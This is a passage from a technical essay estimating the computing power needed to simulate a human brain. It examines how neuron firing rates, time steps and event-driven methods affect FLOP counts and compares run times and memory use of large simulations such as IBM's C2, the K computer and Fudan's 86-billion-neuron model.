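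Learning could also require constant updates. If each synapse has internal variables that keep changing between spikes, every FLOP per synapse per millisecond adds 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Many learning rules don't need updates between spikes. Brette and colleagues tested one that changes a synapse's weight when a spike arrives, by an amount that depends on how close in time the spike is to the receiving neuron's nearest spike. The computation needed for such a rule grows with the firing rate, as it does for delivering spikes.

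The sparse FLOPs assumption is therefore well supported for ordinary signals at chemical synapses, since a known simulation method performs no computation for quiet synapses. It is much less certain for learning, because nobody knows how many variables a synapse uses to learn or how often they interact.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom counted time steps in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, their 2008 report on simulating a brain in enough detail to copy it. AI Impacts gives their figures for the three levels of detail that workshop participants considered most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s, a detailed simulation of the neurons' electrical behaviour would need 10^22, and one that also included the chemicals involved in metabolism would need 10^25.

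They multiplied the number of elements by the FLOPs per element and by the number of time steps a second. Carlsmith points out that the figure for the spiking network seems inconsistent with this method, because 10^15 elements, 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 steps a second give 10^19, not 10^18. His impression is that all the estimates in the chart were very rough.

Either way, most of the total comes from counting time steps. If the 10^15 elements are synapses and a program computes each one only when a spike arrives, then at one spike a second and ten FLOPs per spike it needs 10^16 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the corrected figure. An estimate can therefore also reach 10^16 with a realistic average firing rate, if it uses a synapse count this high. Updating the neurons with Izhikevich's model would add 13%.

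The same change would not work for the most detailed simulation. Chemical reactions continue whether or not a neuron fires, so a program that simulates them has to keep computing between spikes. People who think a brain simulation must include this chemistry have good reason to ignore both the average and the peak firing rate.

### Reading 100 a second as an updating rate

The best defence of the peak-rate figure treats the 100 as the number of times a second a program updates each synapse. With 10^14 synapses and one FLOP per update, the total is still 10^16 FLOP/s, even if neurons fire far less than 100 times a second.

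This fits some published arguments better than a claim about firing does. Kurzweil's 200 transactions a second was the maximum rate at which a connection could act, not its actual rate. On LessWrong, V_V argued for the higher rate on the basis of updates rather than spikes.

Ordinary artificial neural networks also work this way. On each pass, the computer typically multiplies every connection's weight by the sending unit's output, even if that output is zero. Carlsmith quotes the chipmaker Cerebras as saying that half to nearly all of the numbers in deep-learning data are often zeros, and that multiplying by them is wasteful. A network with 10^14 connections that made 100 passes a second would need 10^16 multiplications each second and about as many additions.

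The time step can reasonably be based on the peak rate. If no neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, 10-millisecond steps can give each spike its own step, so a single yes or no per step records every spike. But the fast-spiking human neurons that Wang's team tested reached an average maximum of 338 spikes a second. Recording their spikes separately would take steps of about 3 milliseconds, which raises the total to 3.4×10^16 FLOP/s.

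A more serious problem is that the right time step depends on how precisely a simulation must time spikes. Carlsmith uses 10 milliseconds as an example of a coarse resolution, partly because one model of the retina uses it. Eliasmith typically uses 1 millisecond. Some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons need steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce certain features of their behaviour. If a program updates all 10^14 synapses at every step, these time steps give 10^16, 10^17 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

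Brette and colleagues tested how much the time step matters. They gave a simulated integrate-and-fire neuron the same random input in an exact event-driven simulation and in clock-driven simulations with steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 milliseconds. Its spike times soon differed between simulations, and under strong input some spikes disappeared or extra ones appeared, although the overall statistics stayed similar. In a network of 225 neurons, the choice of method could delay, remove or create moments when most of the cells fired together. When they added learning that depended on spike timing, even the average firing rate and the distribution of synaptic weights could change.

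These results show that coarse time steps can change how a simulation behaves, but not that a brain depends on such precise timing. Carlsmith mentions a simulation in which changing a single spike completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. But real brains cope with noise that shifts their spikes, so they probably don't rely on every spike arriving at an exact moment. He suspects that firing rates are enough in many cases, though some sensory systems use spike timing that is precise to the millisecond or better.

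If coarse timing is good enough, a 10-millisecond step may be reasonable, but the program still doesn't need to update every synapse at every step. At one spike a second, a synapse receives a spike in one of every hundred steps, so 99% of the updates add zero. Skipping them reduces the synaptic work from 10^16 FLOP/s to 10^14 without changing the result, as long as the sparse FLOPs assumption holds.

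Which count to use therefore depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone planning to run a particular program should count every operation it performs, including those on zeros. But an estimate of how much computing power would be sufficient can assume a more efficient program that does the same job. Such a program exists for ordinary synaptic signals. The computation it needs is an amount that depends on the average firing rate, plus the amount needed to update the neurons.

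### Peak speed and achieved speed

Another argument for the peak rate is that it allows a fair comparison with computer chips, whose advertised speeds are also maximums. The V100 reaches 10^14 FLOP/s only when its arithmetic circuits are fully occupied, and many programs don't come close to that. On this view, an estimate for the brain should likewise count every synapse as if it were working as fast as it can.

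A chip can run at close to its rated speed for as long as it has power, cooling and suitable work, but a brain has nowhere near enough energy to keep all its neurons firing at 100 spikes a second. A program can also use a chip's idle circuits for other work, since they can multiply any numbers, while a quiet synapse can only carry signals from one particular neuron to another.

The argument does point to a real problem on the computer's side. A shortage of memory or bandwidth, which Carlsmith leaves out of his estimates, can keep a machine from using all its FLOP/s, so the same work requires a machine with a higher rating. Suppose a hybrid simulation achieved 10% of its hardware's rated speed. It would need 1.4×10^16 rated FLOP/s to do 1.4×10^15 useful ones. This happens to be close to the peak-rate figure, but the tenfold increase comes from the hardware and the program, and improving either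 could reduce it. Raising the firing rate to account for the increase would hide its source. Raising the rate to 100 and also allowing for 10% efficiency would give 1.1×10^17.

A simulation that runs in real time needs spare capacity for moments when many neurons fire together, but the hybrid program doesn't need much. If the whole brain briefly fired at ten times its usual rate of one spike a second, the computation would rise by only 64%, from 1.4×10^15 to 2.3×10^15 FLOP/s, because the neuron updates would take as much computation as before.

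## Whether rare firing reduces the work further

When neurons fire once a second, the hybrid program uses 93% of its FLOPs to update neurons, and 999 of every 1,000 updates end without the neuron firing. Since the result is nearly always the same, a better program might determine it with fewer FLOPs.

Information theory measures how predictable the answer is. If a neuron fires in any given millisecond with probability p, independently of what it did before, its yes or no carries on average:

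**H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits**

| Spikes a second | Probability of firing in a millisecond | Bits a second | Bits per spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 470 | 4.7 |

These figures are upper limits for timing to the nearest millisecond, because a real neuron's spikes are not independent, partly due to the refractory period, and any dependence between them makes them more predictable. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* gives a quicker version of the calculation. A single spike that could occur in any of 1,000 milliseconds carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and timing it to the nearest microsecond only doubles that.

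A neuron that fires once a second therefore produces at most about a fortieth as much information as one that fires 100 times a second, but simulating the slower neuron may take more than a fortieth of the work needed for the faster one.

### Short answers can take a lot of work

The number of bits needed to record a neuron's spikes doesn't limit how much computation it takes to determine them. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long. Finding its two prime factors took the equivalent of one processor core running for 900 years. By his estimate, a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second, so RSA-240 would fit into less than a tenth of a second of that input. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers, but the amount of information they receive and send doesn't rule it out.

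Whether a neuron fires resembles the answer to a satisfiability problem, which asks whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The answer is a single bit, but most computer scientists believe that every method of finding it requires a huge search for some formulas. If the answer were "no" for 999 formulas in 1,000, the answers would carry little information, but finding the exception could still require checking all the formulas.

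The same inference gives an absurd result for the whole brain. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, estimated that various kinds of movement carry 10 to 40 bits of information a second. One to four neurons firing once a second could produce that much.

Several of Carlsmith's experts nevertheless took the limited traffic in and out of a neuron as a sign that its computation is simple. Carlsmith thought this might well be a good argument, but he could not say how to get from bits to FLOP/s. The missing premise is that some cheap test can rule out firing most of the time. Then:

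**average cost = cost of the cheap test + q × cost of the full calculation**

Here q is the fraction of cases that the quick test leaves undecided. It can't be lower than the fraction in which the neuron fires, but it can be much higher, because a neuron might spend most of its time close to the threshold without crossing it. The test also needs the neuron's current voltage, and updating that takes work too.

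The most optimistic version assumes the test takes no computation and sets q to the firing rate. Carlsmith reads an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar this way. The estimate counts 1,200 FLOPs per spike, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, and apparently none between spikes. With 10^11 neurons firing once a second, the total is 1.2×10^14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what running the model continuously would take. But a simulation still has to determine that each neuron stays silent for the other 999 milliseconds.

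### Jumping ahead and predicting the next spike

For the simplest neuron models, a program can skip quiet periods. Without input, the voltage of an integrate-and-fire neuron, measured from its resting level, decays as V(t) = V(0)e^(−t/τ), where τ is a constant. One exponential and one multiplication give the voltage at any later time, so 50 quiet milliseconds take one calculation instead of 50, one for each millisecond. If each input changes the voltage instantly, the neuron can fire only when an input arrives, so the program needs to check for firing only at those times.

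In many models, the effect of an input builds up gradually, so the voltage may keep rising after the last input spike arrives. The program then has to predict whether and when the voltage will reach the threshold. *Event-driven simulations of a plastic, spiking neural network* (2011) describes doing this with a numerical search or a table computed in advance. The next input can invalidate the prediction, and since the neuron rarely fires, most searches would find no spike.

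Mo and Tao (2022), in *EvtSNN*, avoid most of these searches with a one-line test:

**g ≥ θ/τᵥ + (θ − v)/τ_g**

Here g is the neuron's total excitatory input, v is its voltage, θ is the threshold, and τᵥ and τ_g are the decay time constants of the voltage and the input. The first term on the right is the input needed to outweigh the leak at the threshold, and the second is the input needed to raise the voltage to the threshold. If g is smaller than their sum, the neuron cannot fire without further input, and the program skips a calculation involving logarithms and powers.

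*Perfect spike detection via time reversal* (Krishnan, Porta Mana and colleagues, 2017) derives an exact test for spikes by working backwards from the threshold to find which combinations of voltage and current would lead to a spike within a given interval. The program checks whether the neuron's present state is among them, and calculates the time of the spike only if it is. In the paper's simulations, two simple inequalities were enough to rule out a spike in 90 to 100% of checks. The missing premise therefore holds for this kind of neuron, with q at most about 10%.

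The saving was still small because deciding whether the neuron fired had never been the main part of the work. In one simulation, a neuron received 250,000 input spikes a second and fired 7 times a second. The program updated the neuron's voltage and current at every input, or about 36,000 times for each spike it fired. Simulations ran 8 to 33% slower with the exact test than with a simple check of the voltage after each update. At realistic synapse strengths, the simple check missed fewer than one spike per million checks.

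These methods also depend on equations that a program can solve exactly. According to Brette and colleagues, this excludes the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and Izhikevich's model still lacked a suitable method in 2007. *A General and Efficient Method for Incorporating Precise Spike Times* (Hanuschkin, Kunkel and colleagues, 2010) mentions techniques that have extended event-driven simulation to more integrate-and-fire models. The estimate of 1.3×10^15 FLOP/s for updating neurons uses Izhikevich's model, so it can't be reduced just by assuming that a program skips quiet periods.

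### The load from incoming spikes

A neuron that rarely fires can still receive input constantly. If each synapse receives one spike a second, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives 1,000 spikes a second, so updating it at every spike takes as many updates as updating it every millisecond. With 10,000 synapses, it takes ten times as many.

This load depends little on the neuron's own firing rate. In tests reported in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, a model neuron fired about 17 times a second when it received 8,000 input spikes a second, and about 47 times when it received 10,000. Its firing rate nearly tripled, but an event-driven program would have needed only 25% more updates.

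Any further reduction in work depends on how often the neurons sending the input fire. The table shows how many 1-millisecond steps contain at least one input if spikes arrive at random times.

| Synapses per neuron | Average spikes a second | Inputs per neuron per second | Steps with an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 63% |
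| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | nearly all |

A program could keep fixed time steps but skip every neuron that has no input in the current step. Suppose a network has 10^11 integrate-and-fire neurons with 1,000 synapses each, and uses five FLOPs per neuron update and one per synaptic event. At 0.1 spikes a second, skipping reduces the total almost ninefold, from 5.1×10^14 to about 6×10^13 FLOP/s. At one spike a second, it reduces the total only from 6×10^14 to 4.2×10^14. With 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike a second, it saves almost nothing. Rare firing can therefore reduce the work of updating neurons, but only if the whole network fires rarely enough that many neurons have no input in a given step.

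A fully event-driven program also has to keep its events in order. *Continuous Spike Times in Exact Discrete-Time Simulations* (2007) considers a network of 10^5 neurons for which a clock-driven program with a 0.1-millisecond step and an event-driven program both need 10^9 neuron updates a second. The clock-driven program is then faster because it doesn't have to schedule events, although the paper also criticises this way of comparing efficiency.

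A conventional event-based program advances all N neurons to the time of the next spike, so its work per spike grows in proportion to N. *SparseProp* (2023) uses better scheduling to reduce that work to something proportional to K log N, where K is the number of synapses per neuron. For 10^11 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, K log₂ N is about 37,000. If each unit were one operation, which is probably optimistic, simulating the brain would take 3.7×10^15 operations a second at one spike per neuron per second and 3.7×10^14 at 0.1. The hybrid program with Izhikevich's neurons needs 1.4×10^15 and 1.3×10^15 FLOP/s at those rates, so the event-based program would need fewer operations only at the lower rate.

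Timings of actual programs can make rare firing seem to save more work than it does. Mo and Tao connected 200 input neurons, firing 10 times a second, to 200 output neurons that fired about once every four seconds. Their event-driven simulator took 0.034 seconds to simulate ten seconds of activity, while Brian2, a widely used clock-driven simulator, took 0.31 to 0.67 seconds with 1-millisecond steps. But each output neuron received 2,000 spikes a second, so the event-driven simulator updated the output neurons twice as often as Brian2 did. Its speed must therefore have come mainly from how it was written. For example, it calculated the decay once for all 200 output neurons, which works because they receive the same spikes at the same moments. In larger networks, the faster version of Brian2 took less time than the event-driven simulator.

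### Batches and longer time steps

Christiano suggested that a program doesn't need to decide at every time step whether a neuron fires. It could collect the inputs over a longer period and then work out all the spikes in that period at once. If signals flow in only one direction, the period can be any length, because the program can finish one layer of neurons before starting the next. But the brain is full of loops, so a neuron's spikes can affect its own later inputs. The period can still safely last as long as a spike takes to travel, because the neuron's spikes can't affect its inputs any sooner.

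Brette and colleagues describe the same condition for whole networks. If every spike takes longer to arrive than the batch lasts, the neurons can't influence each other during that batch, so the program can process each one separately.

How much arithmetic this saves depends on how much work each batch still requires. Suppose an integrate-and-fire neuron is 10 millivolts below its threshold, and the excitatory inputs in a 5-millisecond batch could raise it by at most 4 millivolts. It can't fire, so one check replaces five. The program still has to scale each input for its decay, add it to the voltage and include it in the running total for the check, which takes about three FLOPs per input. In the example with 10^14 synapses and one spike a second, that comes to 3×10^14 FLOP/s, half of what the ordinary clock needs. The real saving would be smaller because cortical neurons receive strong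 excitation and inhibition that roughly cancel. The excitatory inputs alone would often be enough to reach the threshold, and the program would have to go through those batches in detail.

Lengthening the time step from 1 to 10 milliseconds cuts the number of neuron updates by a factor of ten, but the simulation loses the order of events within each step. Mo and Tao point out that this causes a problem for groups of neurons that inhibit each other, where the first to fire should silence the rest. If several reach the threshold in the same step, they all fire before the inhibition takes effect.

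In their test, the size of the error also depended on the program. Brian2 produced 587 output spikes with steps of 1 millisecond, 519 with steps of 0.1 milliseconds and 511 with steps of 0.01 milliseconds. The last figure matches the event-driven result. Another clock-driven simulator, BindsNET, produced 499 with steps of 1 millisecond, an error of only 2%. Both simulators took about ten times as long with steps of 0.01 milliseconds as with steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

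Learning can make long steps unusable. The 2011 event-driven study rules them out for learning that depends on spike timing. Other learning rules have variables that keep changing even when no spike arrives. *Reducing the computational footprint for real-time BCPNN learning* solves the equations of one such rule exactly, so the program updates a synapse only when one of the two neurons it connects fires. That wouldn't work for a rule that depended on every fluctuation in the receiving neuron's voltage, because other inputs keep changing the voltage between those spikes.

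### Rates in place of spikes

If only the number of spikes in a period matters, a program could replace individual spikes with a firing rate that it updates occasionally. Neuroscientists disagree about how often a rate is enough. Carlsmith notes that many experiments report rates, and that some neural prostheses count spikes in windows of 20 or 100 milliseconds. One common argument for rates is that the timing of a neuron's spikes changes when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, so the rate is a more reliable signal if it varies less. The neuroscientist Romain Brette objects that the changes in timing needn't be random, since the neuron's state and its other inputs may have changed between trials.

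Barn owls use the timing of spikes to locate sounds, and neurons in the salamander's eye use it to signal visual patterns. Modeling the whole brain with one coarse time step would therefore be risky, even if firing rates are enough in many parts of it.

Even where firing rates are good enough, simulating them instead of individual spikes doesn't necessarily save work when neurons rarely fire. A rate is a number, so each synapse needs a multiplication and an addition at every update, which is 20 FLOPs a second with ten updates a second, however often neurons fire. If each spike would take one FLOP, using rates reduces the work fivefold for a synapse that receives 100 spikes a second but increases it twentyfold for one that receives a single spike a second. With rates, 10^14 synapses would need 2×10^15 FLOP/s, more than the hybrid program needs with Izhikevich's neurons.

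The program could skip rates of zero, but a neuron that fires once a second is silent in about nine out of ten 100-millisecond windows, so skipping the zeros is close to counting spikes again. Rate models also need continuous interaction between neurons, whereas most efficient spiking simulations send discrete events, as Hahne et al. (2016) point out in *Integration of continuous-time dynamics in a spiking neural network simulator*. A large saving would require using one rate for many neurons, which assumes that their individual differences don't matter.

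### One neuron's peak and the network's peak

A single neuron's peak rate has almost no effect on how large a computer has to be. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that fires 200 times a second produces 2×10^5 synaptic events a second, out of 10^14 in a brain whose neurons average one spike a second. Different neurons peak at different times, so the computer doesn't need enough capacity for all of them to peak at once.

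A real-time machine needs enough computing power for the moments when the network as a whole is busiest. *Event management for large scale event-driven digital hardware spiking neural networks* (2013) notes that an event-driven simulation can advance simulated time slowly when the network produces many events. A machine that keeps up on average may therefore fall behind during a burst of activity.

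Suppose that 10% of the brain's neurons each fire once within the same 10 milliseconds. With 10^14 synapses, that makes 10^13 synaptic events, or a rate of 10^15 per second during the burst. If every neuron fired once in those 10 milliseconds, the rate would be 10^16 per second, even if each neuron's average firing rate were low. A machine that could lag by 100 milliseconds would need only about a tenth of that capacity, because it could spread the work over that time.

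Nobody has measured such a peak for a whole brain. Brette and colleagues simulated a small network in which most or all of the cells sometimes fired together, but strong external input was driving them. In a patch of rat cortex, Kerr's team found that only about 10% of neurons were active during any Up state. A tenfold allowance for bursts is therefore easier to defend than a hundredfold one, though there is little evidence for either.

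The spare capacity needed for a burst also depends on the program. *Enabling Large-Scale Simulations With the GENESIS Neuronal Simulator* reports tests in which raising the average firing rate from 11.7 to 47 spikes a second increased the running time by less than 20%. Such a program needs little extra capacity for bursts, but it also saves little time when the network is quiet.

A program that skips idle neurons, by contrast, needs a machine large enough to handle bursts of activity. In the example with 1,000 synapses per neuron, skipping reduced the work nearly ninefold at 0.1 spikes a second. If activity rose tenfold during a burst, to one spike a second, skipping would reduce the work by only 30%. Rare firing would still save energy most of the time, but the machine could be only slightly smaller.

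## What brain simulations cost on real machines

The totals so far are theoretical counts of arithmetic operations. Several teams have simulated networks of billions of neurons and reported how long each simulated second took, so we can check the counts and see how much the firing rate matters in practice.

### From a cat's cortex to the K computer

Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), in *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, ran IBM's hybrid simulator C2 on Dawn, a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. One of their networks had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, each simulated second took 643 seconds of computing per hertz (one spike per second) of average firing rate. With 1-millisecond steps, it took 83 seconds per hertz.

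Dividing a simulator's run time by the firing rate makes it look faster than it is. For an earlier rat-sized network, Modha (2007), in *Supercomputing 2007*, gives 9 seconds per simulated second on this measure. A survey of large simulations by Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, lists the same network at 65 seconds with an average of 7.2 spikes a second, and 65 ÷ 7.2 is about 9. IBM's later summary describes that run as 10 times slower than real time, but it was 65 times slower. If the cat-sized network's figure was also divided by the firing rate, simulating one second at its listed average of 19.1 spikes a second took about 12,000 seconds, or more than three hours.

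IBM used the 2009 results to estimate what a human cortex would take. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, describes a model 4.5% the size of the human cortex that ran at 1/83 of real time on a machine rated at 0.5×10^15 FLOP/s. He projected that the full cortex in real time would need over 10^18 FLOP/s and 4,000 terabytes of memory, and that this might be possible in 2019. Simple scaling gives nearly the same speed:

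**0.5×10^15 × 83 ÷ 0.045 = 9.2×10^17 FLOP/s**

This figure is the rated speed of a machine as inefficient as Dawn, not the number of operations the model needs. For 10^9 neurons and 10^13 synapses at one spike a second, the hybrid formula with Izhikevich's neurons gives 2.3×10^13 FLOPs per simulated second. In the 83 seconds Dawn took to simulate that second, it could in principle have done 1,800 times as many. C2 also simulated learning at synapses and four types of synaptic channel, so it needed more operations than the formula gives, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap.

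In 2013, a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion randomly connected neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. Each simulated second took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors, according to RIKEN (2013), the research institute that announced the result. Lu's survey lists 2,482 seconds for a slightly larger version. It also lists a 2019 simulation on the same computer that took only 322 seconds, with more than three times as many neurons and fewer processors. Connections in the later network depended on the distance between neurons, so the program could keep most neighbours on the same or nearby processors. The survey gives no firing rate for the earlier network, so a difference in activity may also have contributed to the difference in speed.

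In 2012, IBM used another program, Compass, to simulate 1.37×10^14 synapses, a number comparable to that in a human brain. The run was 1,542 times slower than real time (Modha 2012, *1014*). It used the neurons of TrueNorth, a chip IBM was designing, and Modha states that it was not a biologically realistic simulation of a brain.

### Networks with as many neurons as a human brain

Lu and colleagues at Fudan University built a model with 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. Its long-range wiring follows scans of one person's brain. The team ran it in 1-millisecond steps on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). When the neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, each simulated second took 65 seconds to run.

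The number of synapses in the model is uncertain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) assigns 69 billion of the neurons to the cerebellum, with an average of 100 incoming synapses each, and gives nearly all the others 1,000. That makes about 24 trillion synapses, half the published total. One possible explanation is that each connection acts through two kinds of receptor and the total counts both. Depending on which figure is right, the model has between 7% and 27% of the 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses that AI Impacts estimated for a real brain.

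*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of up to 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, with neurons firing about 8 times a second, on 1,024 GPUs of an Italian machine. Its figure for JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is an extrapolation, though Futurism reported in January 2026 that the team had shown that a network with the human cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run there. To estimate the needs of larger networks, the team had four processes each build their share of one. This measured memory and construction time but simulated no spikes, so it doesn't show how fast a cortex-sized network would run.

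Simulations with more detailed neurons are far smaller. In 2025, a team used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). GeekWire reports that the program divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. The Fudan run took twice as long per simulated second but had about 9,000 times as many neurons.

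| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Time step | Average spikes a second | Machine | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM C2, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | one compartment | 0.1 ms | 19.1 | Dawn, 147,456 processors | about 12,000 |
| IBM Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | TrueNorth chip | 1 ms | 8.1 | Blue Gene/Q, 262,144 cores | 388 |
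| K computer, 2014 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | – | 0.1 ms | – | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| K computer, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | – | 0.1 ms | 4 | 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| Fudan, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | integrate-and-fire | 1 ms | 7 | 14,012 GPUs | 65 |
| Fugaku, 2025 | 9 to 10 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | – | – | Fugaku | up to 32 |

### How run time responds to the firing rate

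The runs in the table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of firing rate. Lu and colleagues tested this effect directly by adjusting the strength of the synapses to make the same 86 billion neurons fire faster, then timing the program at three average rates. The last three columns show how much run time would increase if it were proportional to the number of spikes, or to the FLOPs in the hybrid formula. Izhikevich counted 5 FLOPs per update for a basic integrate-and-fire neuron. The Fudan simulation also updates four kinds of synapse and a random background input for each neuron, which brings the count to roughly 30.

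| Average spikes a second | Seconds per simulated second | Measured increase | Proportional to spikes | Formula, 5 FLOPs per update | Formula, 30 FLOPs per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 78.8 | 1.21 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 118.8 | 1.83 | 4.29 | 2.44 | 1.38 |

With 4.3 times as many spikes, the program took 1.8 times as long. This increase is between the formula's two predictions and well below what we would expect if run time depended only on the number of synaptic events. A straight line through the results at the two lower rates gives about 55 seconds at one spike a second, only 15% less than at seven. A line through the results at the two higher rates gives about 305 seconds at 100 spikes a second. By these rough extrapolations, raising the firing rate 100-fold, from an average of one spike a second to a peak of 100, would multiply the run time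 by only 5 or 6.

Lu and colleagues also drove a smaller network, without the cerebellum and brainstem, to an average of about 170 spikes a second. Each simulated second then took up to 140 seconds to run. They call such high rates biologically meaningless and tested them only to see the effect on speed.

The Fudan timings also show that IBM's way of reporting speed, which divides run time by firing rate, is misleading. It gives 9.3, 5.3 and 4.0 seconds, so the program appears to speed up as the neurons fire more, although each simulated second takes longer to run.

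A performance model in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) predicts that firing rate doesn't affect run time below a certain threshold, and that above it run time rises almost in proportion to firing rate. For the paper's reconstructed brain tissue, where each neuron takes a lot of computation, the threshold is so high that firing rate normally has no effect. This agrees with the hybrid formula, where the more computation each neuron update takes, the higher the firing rate must be before synapses take more computation than neurons. The GENESIS tests fit the same pattern, since a fourfold increase in firing added less than 20% to run time.

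On machines that have to keep up with real time, the firing rate instead affects how many cores a simulation needs. SpiNNaker, a computer made of many small low-power processor cores, runs every 0.1-millisecond step in exactly 0.1 milliseconds, so its speed doesn't vary. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), the load changed with activity only on the cores that handled synapses. A core discarded any spikes it couldn't process within a step. *Dynamic neural manifolds for flexible closed-loop control on neuromorphic hardware* (2026) tested the newer SpiNNaker 2 chip and found that processing time rose linearly with the number of spikes in a step. The network had only 500 neurons, and each step always finished in well under the 1 millisecond allowed.

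### Why so little of the rated speed gets used

Fudan's GPUs had a combined rating of 1.26×10^17 FLOP/s and took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity at 7 spikes a second. At that rating, they could have done 8.2×10^18 FLOPs in those 65 seconds. With 30 FLOPs per neuron update, the hybrid formula gives 2.9×10^15 FLOPs for the simulated second, so the GPUs could have done about 2,800 times the estimated arithmetic.

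Lu and colleagues measured how fast the GPUs did arithmetic at different stages of the program. Each GPU was rated at about 9,000 billion FLOP/s. With neurons firing 7 times a second, each GPU reached 150 billion FLOP/s (1.7% of its rating) when calculating synaptic currents, 54 billion (0.6%) when updating voltages, and 2 to 3 billion (about 0.03%) when adding up arriving spikes.

Scattered memory access explains the last figure. A GPU fetches neighbouring memory locations together, which is efficient when the program needs all of them. If only a few neurons have fired, the data for their synapses are scattered across memory, and most of each fetch is wasted. When the firing rate rose to 30 spikes a second, the speed of processing spikes from neurons on the same GPU doubled to 4.6 billion FLOP/s, presumably because more of each fetch was useful. Rare firing therefore reduces the number of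 operations but makes each one slower.

GPUs are idle some of the time because the next step can't begin until the slowest GPU has finished the current one. The average GPU in the Fudan run held about 6 million neurons, but some held up to 61 million.

Delivering spikes also takes a larger share of the run time than of the FLOPs. In the worked example of the hybrid program, 93% of the FLOPs went to updating neurons. But *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) reports that spike delivery takes up the largest part of the run time in networks of up to billions of neurons, even without learning. As the simulations grew from 2 to 512 processes, delivery took almost four times as long. In still larger simulations its share fell below half, but only because communication between the machines took longer. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*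 (2024) found that faster neuron updates did not improve performance on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. It suggests this is because transferring spikes takes much longer than updating neurons.

Other delays occur at every time step, whether or not any neuron fires. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts four tasks on a GPU for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. Starting each task takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the program can't run more than about ten times faster than real time. At a hundred times real time, each step would have to finish in 1 microsecond, and sending a message between computers takes 0.5 microseconds even on a modern network.

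Senk and colleagues also compare how different systems handle the same network, a model of all the neurons and synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortex. It has about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In ten simulated seconds it produces 2.47 million spikes, or roughly 2.5 per neuron per second, and 9.6 billion synaptic events. These are some of the results:

| System | Year | Seconds per simulated second | Microjoules per synaptic event |
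|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 20 | 4.4 |
| NEST program, 24 conventional processors | 2018 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| SpiNNaker with improved software | 2019 | 1 | 0.60 |
| NEST program, 4 conventional processors | 2022 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| GeNN program, one consumer GPU | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

The fastest system runs the same network, with the same firing rates, 400 times as fast as the slowest. SpiNNaker became 20 times faster in a year with the same type of chip, mostly through better software, though the second test also used twice as many boards. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s based on run time therefore mostly reflects how well the program suits the machine.

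The same problem affects a hopeful comparison by Wang and Aimone (2024) in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*. They note that the Fudan run had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale computer (10^18 FLOP/s), and conclude that modeling every synapse would take roughly the computing power of today's largest machines. That may be true for a slow simulation. But at its present efficiency, the Fudan program would need hardware rated at 8×10^18 FLOP/s to simulate even that tenth of the synapses in real time.

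### Memory for 10^14 synapses

A simulation's memory needs depend on what it stores for each synapse. A weight can fit in one byte, but the program must also store which neuron the synapse connects to. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or about 5 bytes, so a full address takes more space than the weight. Gizmodo reported that the K computer run used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons. The table shows how many 64-gigabyte GPUs it would take to hold 10^14 synapses.

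| Stored for each synapse | Bytes | Total memory | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only | 1 | 100 terabytes | about 1,600 |
| Weight and full address | 6 | 600 terabytes | about 9,400 |
| Record used on the K computer | 24 | 2,400 terabytes | 37,500 |

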